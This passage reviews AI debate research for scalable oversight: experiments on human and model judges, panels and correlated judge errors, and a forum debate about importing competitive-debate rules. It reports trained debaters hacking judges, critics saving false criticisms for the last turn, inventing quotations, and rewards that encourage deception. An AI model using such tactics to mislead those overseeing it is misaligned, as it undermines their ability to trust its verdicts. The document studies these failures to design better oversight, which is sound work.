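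The critic also had the last word in DeepMind's main protocol, so speaking last cannot explain the difference. But that critic had only one turn, so it could not pretend to agree first and attack later. Nobody has trained the same models on the same problems while changing only the word limit, the number of turns or the difficulty, so the importance of each is uncertain.

The experiments also give conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was about as useful as a carefully selected one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that a proposer in a long training run has time to learn which errors a fixed critic misses, whereas selecting among 50 solutions to a single question gives it much less opportunity.

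The researchers could check the answers to all of these tasks. In essay writing or open-ended research, a critic's complaint may be a matter of opinion, and judge hacking would be harder to detect. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller debaters and judges on such tasks and using a stronger model, which takes no part in the training, to assess the results.

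## Judge experiments: prior beliefs, instructions and panels

In the training experiments, debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Competitive debate leagues make judges more reliable by asking them to set aside their views on the topic and decide only on what the debaters argued, and by using panels for important rounds. Leagues developed these norms to be fair to competitors, but an overseer needs to know whether they also help a judge find the right answer.

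### Judges who start with a false belief

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as commercial supersonic aircraft. US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft, but someone who thinks the aircraft never existed will probably believe the policy dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate.

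Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates in simultaneous turns. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged alone, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

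The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%. Tossing a coin would have raised its accuracy by almost nine percentage points on average. The two groups' final accuracies also differ by only about nine points, which could easily be due to chance given the group sizes the percentages imply (92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy).

Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% beforehand. This suggests that people may have changed their general belief as well as their answer, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

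Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgements were right after the debate. Among the 27.6% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. An overseer could accept these confident judgements and send the rest for further review, but a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when the assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept a false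 belief may have been following the first instruction.

### Contested factual claims

People hold stronger opinions about COVID-19 than about little-known technologies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream scientific views on the disease and half sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks.

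GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions during three rounds. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows judge accuracy before and after each.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
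| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate led by ten points in final accuracy overall and by 15 points among mainstream judges, and both leads were statistically significant. Its lead of about five points among sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

Much of debate's benefit for mainstream judges was that they kept right answers more often. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60.5% of the time and sceptical judges 39.1%. An opposing debater therefore makes judges less likely to give up a correct answer.

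Debate corrected 62% of judges' wrong answers when their initial confidence was below 40%, but only 33% when it was above 70%. Consultancy corrected 42% of the wrong answers held with confidence above 70%, although the difference from debate was not significant. A league can tell judges to set aside their opinions, but these results suggest that judges with firm opinions, who most need that instruction, will find it hardest to follow.

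Mainstream and sceptical judges also started with almost the same accuracy. The claims were so specific that a person's general position on COVID-19 hardly predicted whether they would be right, so choosing judges on that basis would not have helped much.

The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

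Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and beliefs of the human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, models with assigned beliefs came close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows.

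### Trusting the adviser

A judge may have no opinion on the topic but still believe that the AI system is usually right. That belief is often reasonable, which makes it hard to set aside. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this belief by telling participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always.

In their first study, 192 people answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

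| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before using the model | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall improvement, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. It also made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general. The finding about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, though Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when model judges read an opponent's arguments as well as a consultant's.

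Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Cross-examiners in competitive debate also look for contradictions, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model whose false account was consistent.

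The second study gave people more time and outside sources, recruiting 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right, and half also received a list of points to check. Their accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

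This suggests hiding the answer the model gave before an AI debate from the judge, so that the judge cannot defer to it. Designers could do this by assigning the sides at random and removing any sign of the model's preference. However, this also hides useful information, since someone who always accepted the model's answer would have been more accurate than the average participant in the first study.

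### Deciding only on what was argued

In a tournament, it is fair for judges to ignore what they know about the topic. Debaters cannot answer an objection that the judge never mentions, and a team shouldn't lose because it drew a judge with a degree in the subject.

For oversight, the same restraint can waste information. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of answer A before a debate, and judges this confident are right 80% of the time. The debate then produces arguments that are three times as likely to appear if B is right than if A is. The judge's odds on A fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so A still has a 57% chance of being right. A judge who considers only the debate, treating the two answers as equally likely at the start, would give B a 75% chance. Over 100 such debates, that judge would choose the right answer about 43 times, compared with 57 for a judge who used both the prior belief and the debate.

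This calculation assumes the judge's knowledge is reliable. People in the 2026 debate group were right only 41.3% of the time before reading anything, so they would have done better to ignore their first answers.

Most models without an assigned belief, by contrast, started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data. In these tests, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

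The judges in OpenAI's physics debates, described in *Writeup*, instead assumed that one debater was completely honest. Under this assumption, judges can use their own knowledge to catch a lie, but they must then conclude from it that the other debater is completely honest.

Suppose a debater says that no supersonic airliner ever carried paying passengers. The opponent doesn't respond, but the judge remembers Concorde.

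| Instruction | Effect of the false claim | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decide only on what was argued | The judge accepts it | The opponent may have missed the error |
| Assume that one debater is honest | The judge votes for the opponent | The debater with the right answer may have made a false statement |
| Use all available knowledge | The judge disregards the claim and weighs the other arguments | The judge's memory may be wrong |

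Assuming honesty helps a judge who knows very little, but an overseer cannot simply assume it of two AI systems whose honesty is in doubt. If both debaters have learned to mislead the judge, catching one in a lie is little evidence that the other is right. One NYU judge made a similar mistake by rejecting a correct answer after its defender lied about something else.

None of these experiments compares the instructions directly. Carro and colleagues asked judges which statement they believed, and the OpenAI team used its assumption in informal tests with no control group. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because researchers could show the same transcripts to groups of judges who were given different instructions. They would need to include debates in which the honest side makes a mistake, since the instructions differ most in those cases.

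Letting the judge ask questions is a compromise. If the judge asks about Concorde during the debate, both sides can respond, and the judge can find out whether their own memory is right. The judges at NYU and in Rahman and colleagues' study could ask such questions, but neither experiment measured how much asking them helped.

### How models rate debate speeches

Most AI debate experiments use a model as the judge. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' opinions of debate speeches match people's. It used 631 opening speeches, averaging about 614 words, on 76 topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and various automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

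The researchers asked 23 models to rate the same speeches. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did poorly. Some larger ones agreed with individual human raters about as well as those raters agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the order of the speeches and 0 is none, GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 against the average human ratings. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.53, although it was one of the most advanced models in the test.

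Models that ranked the speeches much as people did still tended to give lower scores, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average score of about 4, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

The harsher score may be more accurate, because the human raters may have been too generous to speeches that sounded fluent. One GPT-2 speech in favour of a higher fuel tax argued that "a tax on fuel will also reduce the cost of fuel". A model that disagrees with people therefore isn't necessarily a worse judge.

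But model judges may also favor good presentation. Five of the best model judges all gave higher scores to speeches by GPT-4.1 than to those by human experts. The human speeches were transcripts of spoken recordings, with hesitations and repetitions, while GPT-4.1's were written in paragraphs, with an introduction, separate arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that this structure may partly explain the higher scores. They did not collect human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches.

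The benchmark measures the quality of a speech, not whether its conclusion is true, so it is closer to a competition ballot than to an oversight verdict. It also covers only opening speeches, so a model that rates these well may still fail to notice when a rebuttal avoids the question.

### When a panel helps

A panel can correct one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges avoid it. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34.3%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Three identical judges are always right or wrong together, so their majority is right only 70% of the time.

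Repeated verdicts from one model have nearly identical errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models several times which of two responses was better and measured how strongly each model's errors were correlated across repeats, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models.

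Under Yang and colleagues' statistical model, a panel of three judges who are each right 70% of the time would be right only about 70.4% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.7. In their experiment, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. DeepMind's practice of taking eight verdicts from one judge can make a reward more precise, but probably offers little protection against errors the judge makes consistently.

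Combining models' ratings of speeches gave similar results. Sternlicht and colleagues averaged the ratings of three weak models that had each scored between 0.38 and 0.40, and the combination scored 0.45. Averaging the ratings of 15 stronger models gave 0.66, the same score as the best of them alone.

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel in the 2026 experiment. For the human votes, they combined individual answers after the experiment. Weighted voting gave more confident people more influence.

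| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | None held |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | None held |
| People who discussed the debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | None held |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | None held |
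| Seven judges drawn from different models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy for people, but most of the 19-point rise came from the debate rather than the panel. Individual judgements in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added about four points and majority voting about one. A majority of three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The evidence that weighting helps is very weak, because the percentages imply that weighted voting was right for 47 of 72 groups and majority voting for 45.

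Neither kind of vote produced a significant gain for the models, and increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. This was partly because the researchers gave most of the judges on half the panels a false belief, so a simple majority would often be wrong unless the debate changed some of their minds. Human panels can have the same problem when a false belief is common.

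Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. This result is relevant to competitive formats because British Parliamentary judges discuss their decision, whereas policy debate panels count separate ballots. The HWS researchers had found that discussion changed judges' rankings but could not tell whether it improved them.

When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mainly made them conform. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority switched 53.8% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges with the right belief also switched more often than those with the wrong one, even though they had been more confident.

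The seven-judge panels of different models did gain six points of accuracy from discussion. However, their accuracy had fallen during the debate, so they finished only three points above where they started. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

A panel's job is harder when the debaters are trying to exploit its errors. An error is systematic if a judge makes it repeatedly for the same reason. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

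Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury needs to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could lead it to, not just on average. A judge who is right about 95% of the small claims at the end of a recursive debate will still be wrong every time if a dishonest debater can always steer the debate to one of the other 5%. A diverse jury makes this harder, because the debater has to find a claim that misleads most of its members. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to defend fixed statements, so they could not search for such claims.

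## Practitioner argument: competition rules proposed as repairs

In May 2026, a former policy debater suggested on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that AI debate should borrow rules from competitive debate. The post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, responded to a presentation of the MATH project, in which the critic had learned to save its attack for the final turn. The author, who had debated for three years in high school, thought policy debate already had a remedy for this tactic. David Africa and Ethan Elasky, former competitors who work on AI debate, were sceptical in the comments.

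The exchange is informed argument. The post's author offered no empirical findings, and Africa mentioned a few private experiments without giving results. All three know how people behave under these rules, but a model in training may respond differently. Some of the experiments described earlier test parts of their proposals.

### The case for borrowing the rules

Debate leagues have spent decades dealing with competitors who try to exploit the rules, and AI debate now has the same problem. Policy debate limits late attacks by banning new arguments in the last four speeches and giving the final speech to the affirmative, which has to prove its case. The post's author notes that legal proceedings have similar stages.

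The author doesn't want AI debates to end in the kind of verdicts that policy debate produces, and calls many of its arguments ridiculous. The author argues only that the rules are worth studying because people have already tested and revised them. When debaters find a way around a rule, the author thinks the league should refine the rule rather than return to a simpler format. The author also competed in Model United Nations, where students represent countries, and found it much easier to win through rhetoric there than in policy debate. In one session, the author led a revolt of heavily armed countries that voted down every disarmament proposal.

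The post also suggests using a separate AI agent for each speaker and judge, so that each can learn the skills of its role. Developers could then rerun a debate with a different model in one role. The author accepts that this would cost more than existing protocols and suggests comparing it with a simpler protocol.

### The case against

Africa thinks competitive debate reveals more about how AI debate could fail than about what it could achieve. Elasky agrees, and points out that the formats under the most pressure, policy and Lincoln-Douglas, have drifted so far that debaters often ignore the resolution. If decades of refinement led to this, a rule's age is weak evidence that it works. Elasky still enjoys policy debate and thinks it is good for students, but neither point bears on whether its verdicts are reliable.

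Africa also objects that extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike, which makes the protocol harder to analyse in theory and may make self-play work less well. People cannot do self-play well, and AI debates will probably look very different from human ones after heavy training. Africa would therefore want a strong reason for each addition.

DeepMind's training runs show a practical drawback of adding speeches. For each problem, Kenton and colleagues chose one turn at random, generated several versions of it and trained the model on the results. With only a solution and a critique, about half of the training went to the solution, which is the part developers most want to improve. Adding a rebuttal would reduce that share to a third, and using the eight speeches of a policy round would reduce it to an eighth. To keep training stable with just two roles, the researchers also had to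 cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value.

Elasky also raised the complexity objection to full speeches, which the post's author had not known about. The author later wondered whether AI safety researchers had learned all they could from "these imperfect games". Elasky still proposed several rules against late attacks, including a version of the ban on new arguments.

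### No new arguments in rebuttals

An invented example shows what the ban can do. A proposer gives a correct solution, a critic responds, the proposer replies and the critic speaks last. The critic has one false criticism, which persuades the judge 70% of the time if unanswered and 30% if the proposer answers it. The critic receives one point if the judge rejects the solution and nothing otherwise.

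The critic earns 0.3 points on average if it raises the criticism in its first turn and the proposer answers it, and 0.7 if it waits until the last turn. A critic trained to win will therefore learn to wait, and the judge will reject 70 of every 100 correct solutions instead of 30.

If the judge applies the ban perfectly, a late criticism earns the critic nothing. The critic does better by speaking early, so wrong rejections fall to 30 in 100. Some remain because the ban controls when the critic attacks but gives it no reason to be honest.

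The result changes if the judge sometimes fails to recognise a late argument as new.

| How often the judge recognises and ignores a late argument | Critic's chance of winning if it waits | Critic's chance of winning if it speaks early |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 30% |
| 25% of the time | 52.5% | 30% |
| 50% of the time | 35% | 30% |
| 75% of the time | 17.5% | 30% |
| Always | 0% | 30% |

The ban changes the critic's choice only if the judge catches more than four in seven late arguments (about 57%). The critic can make them harder to catch by leaving a placeholder in its first turn, such as a remark that the third step needs careful checking. In its last turn, it falsely says that the formula in that step fails for negative numbers. The critic can say that it has only developed its earlier point, and a judge who cannot do the mathematics may agree.

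One of DeepMind's instructions could encourage placeholders of this kind. DeepMind instructed its critic, if it could not find an error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed attention rather than call the solution correct. The critic had only one turn, so it could not later claim a specific error there.

A judge who applies the ban too strictly causes the opposite problem. Suppose the critic finds a real error, the proposer defends it with a new claim, and the critic explains why that claim is false. If the judge rejects the explanation as a new argument, a wrong solution may survive. Elasky's version of the rule therefore allows an argument if it appeared in the first speech or responds directly to something new. He suggests instructing or training the judge to enforce this.

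The rule might be easier to apply in a recursive debate, where the protocol records which sub-claim is in dispute. Elasky suggests that each argument would have to address that sub-claim directly, so a debater could not undermine the sub-claim by attacking a claim higher in the argument tree.

No published experiment has tested a ban on late arguments with trained AI debaters. Under a narrower rule, used in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic decides whether it agrees before anyone makes a speech and cannot change its position. This would stop a critic from agreeing with the solution and then condemning it, as the MATH critic did. Software can enforce the rule without the judge having to classify arguments. However, a critic could still disagree in vague terms at first and save the details for later.

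### Changing who speaks last

In the invented example, if the proposer had the last word, as the affirmative does in policy debate, it could answer every criticism, and the critic would win 30% of the time when it chose to attack. But when the solution is wrong, the proposer could use the last word to make a false defence that nobody answers.

Both effects have appeared in experiments. A rebuttal helped DeepMind's weakened judge, but in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a rebuttal seems to have helped the proposer defend faulty formal proofs.

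DeepMind may have increased this risk by instructing the proposer to try its hardest to argue against the critique, with no exception for valid criticism. A proposer that could admit a mistake might use the last word differently, but it would need a reason to do so.

Policy debate offsets the affirmative's advantage of speaking last by giving it little time to answer two consecutive negative speeches. An AI protocol that copied only the final speech would give the proposer the advantage without the offset. A tight word limit on the proposer's rebuttal could restore it, but might also prevent the proposer from explaining a correct answer.

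Simultaneous final statements would avoid favouring either side. The MATH researchers suggested them as a possible repair, and Elasky recommended simultaneous turns more generally. But in the invented example, they would leave the critic's chance of winning at 70%, because the proposer still could not see the late criticism before writing its own statement. Elasky acknowledged that both debaters might save arguments for the end, and proposed combining simultaneous turns with a ban on new arguments.

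Even when debaters take their turns simultaneously, the judge has to see their statements in some order. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's statement second, so the critic may have kept some advantage from its position. Carro and colleagues swapped the order in each round.

### Stating the whole case at the start

Elasky suggests that, in debates with free-text speeches, each side should set out its whole case first, so that the judge can more easily recognise new arguments later. This resembles a constructive speech and has the same limitation in theory, since it works only for arguments short enough to write out.

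The rule that a critic loses the right to use any objection it leaves out also conflicts with the word limits that prevented judge hacking at DeepMind. A critic with five objections and 150 words has 30 words for each, and the rule gives it a reason to list every possible objection, which is the incentive behind spreading. The post's author asks whether models with a fixed allowance of tokens (the short pieces of text they process) would develop a compressed language that people don't use.

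In its standard instructions, DeepMind took the opposite approach and told the critic to find the single error that changed the final answer, explain it clearly and stop. A single objection is easier for a judge to check, but the critic may have others to raise later. A protocol could require full disclosure only from the proposer, whose solution is already written out, and limit the critic to one objection for the whole debate. This would prevent the critic from adding objections later, but a flawed solution could get through if the critic chose the wrong one to raise.

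*Writeup* describes another way to obtain commitments, by cross-examining saved copies of the debaters. The debaters can establish claims they both accept without putting every detail in a speech. This would reduce how much the judge has to read, but the OpenAI team could test it only with people in place of the copies.

### Paying for another round

The protocol could allow late arguments but let the other side give up some of its reward for another round to answer them. Elasky adapts this idea from the recursion payments that Barnes and Christiano introduced to stop debates from looping.

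In the invented example, the proposer has a 30% chance of winning if it doesn't answer the late criticism and a 70% chance if it does. If winning is worth one point, the reply is worth 0.4 points, so the proposer should buy it for anything less. If it buys the reply for 0.1 points, it expects a net 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 if it stays silent. The critic also has less reason to wait, because it expects an answer whether it raises the criticism early or late.

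Now suppose the solution is wrong and the critic has found the error. This criticism persuades the judge 90% of the time without a reply and 80% with one, so replying would gain the proposer only 0.1 points. If each reply deducted 0.2 points from the proposer's score, the proposer would benefit from answering the false criticism in the first case but not the true one in the second. The deduction can therefore save the judge from reading replies that are unlikely to matter.

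The main advantage over a ban is that the judge doesn't have to decide whether an argument is new. A true objection also still counts if the critic finds it late. However, the proposer has to know how to answer the criticism, and it may not if the criticism is an obfuscated argument. Each extra round also takes the judge's time, which the debaters' payments don't account for unless developers include it in the price.

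A critic could also exploit the payments if it could add another false criticism in each round without losing points. Answering five of them at 0.1 points each would take 0.5 points from the proposer, more than the 0.4 it could gain, so the proposer might as well give up after the first. Deducting points from the critic for each new criticism would discourage this tactic. Barnes and Christiano did not report a test of recursion payments against late attacks, and neither Elasky nor the post's author cites one.

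### Rewarding concessions

A critic that finds no error should say so, but in most training protocols it loses if it does. Elasky pointed out that concessions make little sense in the MATH protocol unless the critic is rewarded for them. DeepMind's critic, which had no such reward, rarely conceded by the end of training.

Allowing draws would be one way to reduce the penalty for conceding. DeepMind tried this in preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than training without a critic and may have been worse. The researchers give no details of the rules, so this is weak evidence against draws in general.

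Elasky and colleagues plan to train debaters with a different reward. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both get nothing if they are right and both lose if they are wrong. In the invented example, suppose the winner of a disagreement gains one point and the loser loses one. A false criticism that nobody answers then earns the critic an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, more than the zero it would get for agreeing. If the proposer can answer, the criticism earns an average of −0.4 points, so the critic should concede.

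The reward for agreeing therefore depends on a rule that prevents successful late attacks and on someone noticing when both debaters are wrong. Without an answer key, the judge must do this, and in the experiments on resolving disagreements, one weak judge accepted almost every answer on which the advisers agreed. A proposer and critic trained with such a judge could agree on any answer, even a wrong one, with little risk of being penalized.

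Even when debaters can concede, they may concede points they don't accept. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater could concede an objection or challenge it and risk the whole debate on the result. *Writeup* points out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. Suppose its opponent would win a dispute over a false objection 88% of the time, but would win the debate 90% of the time after conceding it. The opponent should concede, and a judge who treats the concession as an admission will then believe something false.

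### Penalising false criticism

The MATH researchers suggested a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. This targets dishonesty more directly than a ban on late arguments does, but the judge still has to decide which criticisms are spurious.

Suppose the critic in the invented example loses 0.6 points whenever the judge is not persuaded. Its false criticism, once answered, earns 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.6) = −0.12 points on average, so the critic does better to stay silent. A true criticism that persuades the judge half of the time earns 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2, so the critic should still raise it. But a subtle true criticism might persuade the judge only 30% of the time. It would then earn the same as the false one, so any penalty that discouraged the false criticism would also discourage the true one.

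The penalty also fails if the proposer cannot reply. An unanswered false criticism would still earn an average of 0.52 points, because the judge believes it 70% of the time. A proposer that can reply has an incentive to call every criticism spurious. In DeepMind's debates with a rebuttal, the proposer learned to accuse the critic of bad conduct even without this penalty.

DeepMind's penalty for exceeding the word limit avoided these problems because a program could count the words. Developers could also use software to detect some kinds of false criticism. It could check each quotation against the solution, which would catch the ones that DeepMind's critic invented. It could also test a claim that a program fails on a certain input by running the program on that input. Neither method would help with a disputed interpretation or a missing step in an argument.

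### Switching sides

The post suggests running each debate again with the models on opposite sides, partly to counter the models' tendency to agree. If the same answer wins both times, the result probably doesn't depend on which model argued better. If the same model wins both times, the overseer learns more about persuasive skill than about the answer. The drawback is that every question requires a second debate.

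Switching sides adds much less in self-play, where both debaters are copies of one model. It also fits poorly with a proposer and critic, since the critic would have to defend a solution it had judged wrong.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue best for what they already believe, which suggests another limit. Two models trained on similar data may share a false belief. The side arguing for that belief could then win both debates, and the matching verdicts would give the overseer false confidence.

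### A budget for preparation

The post suggests giving models extra tokens for private reasoning, as an equivalent of the preparation time in policy debate. This could reduce false accusations that result from haste rather than strategy.

The critics at Arcadia Alignment had no such budget, and their false starts gave the judge reason to distrust them. But DeepMind's critic could reason privately at any length and still needed a word limit. Preparation can make an honest critic more accurate, but it can also help a critic rewarded for winning plan a more persuasive attack.

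A pool would also force each side to decide when extra reasoning was worth using. The proposer could use most of the pool on the solution or save some for a reply. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that the best split depends on the task, because extra thinking for the proposer beat debate only on formal proofs. Nobody has compared how the same debaters perform with a pool and with a fixed allowance for each turn.

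### Making agreeable models argue

All these rules assume that the debaters will argue. Africa says AI debaters often don't, because they agree too readily and struggle to adopt the incentives of an advocate. This comes partly from how developers train assistants. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue coherently for its assigned side.

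Instructions can also produce unconvincing advocates. When Kenton and colleagues told their proposer to defend wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But the reward, rather than the model's character, may explain a lack of conflict. Elasky and colleagues abandoned an early design with two proposers because the judge assessed only their final answers, so the proposers had no incentive to engage with each other.

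Developers could train a model to be more combative, for example by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents or training its character directly. Africa cautions that the aggression might spread to the model's behaviour outside debates, that there is no obvious best way to train it, and that a poorly specified advocate might learn to hack the judge. Africa adds, only as an anecdote, that some people become unpleasant after years of debating. The post's author later reported some positive results from a project that closely follows the structure of policy debate and adjusts a model's attention to give it a particular disposition.

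Aggressive character training may be unnecessary, since the reward for winning was enough to make DeepMind's critic combative. The concern about bad habits therefore applies to the reward as well as the persona, especially when one model plays both roles. Developers want to use that model as the proposer, but it also learns to attack as the critic.

Using separate models would prevent the critic's training from affecting the proposer, but Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory needed for the model weights. They cite earlier research in which reward hacking led to wider misalignment, so it is plausible that bad habits learned in debate training would spread. They have not measured whether this happens, and they leave the effects on flattery and deception to future work. Developers could test for it by giving the proposer ordinary requests before and after training, with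 no judge or opponent present, and comparing how often it flatters, bluffs or refuses to admit a mistake.
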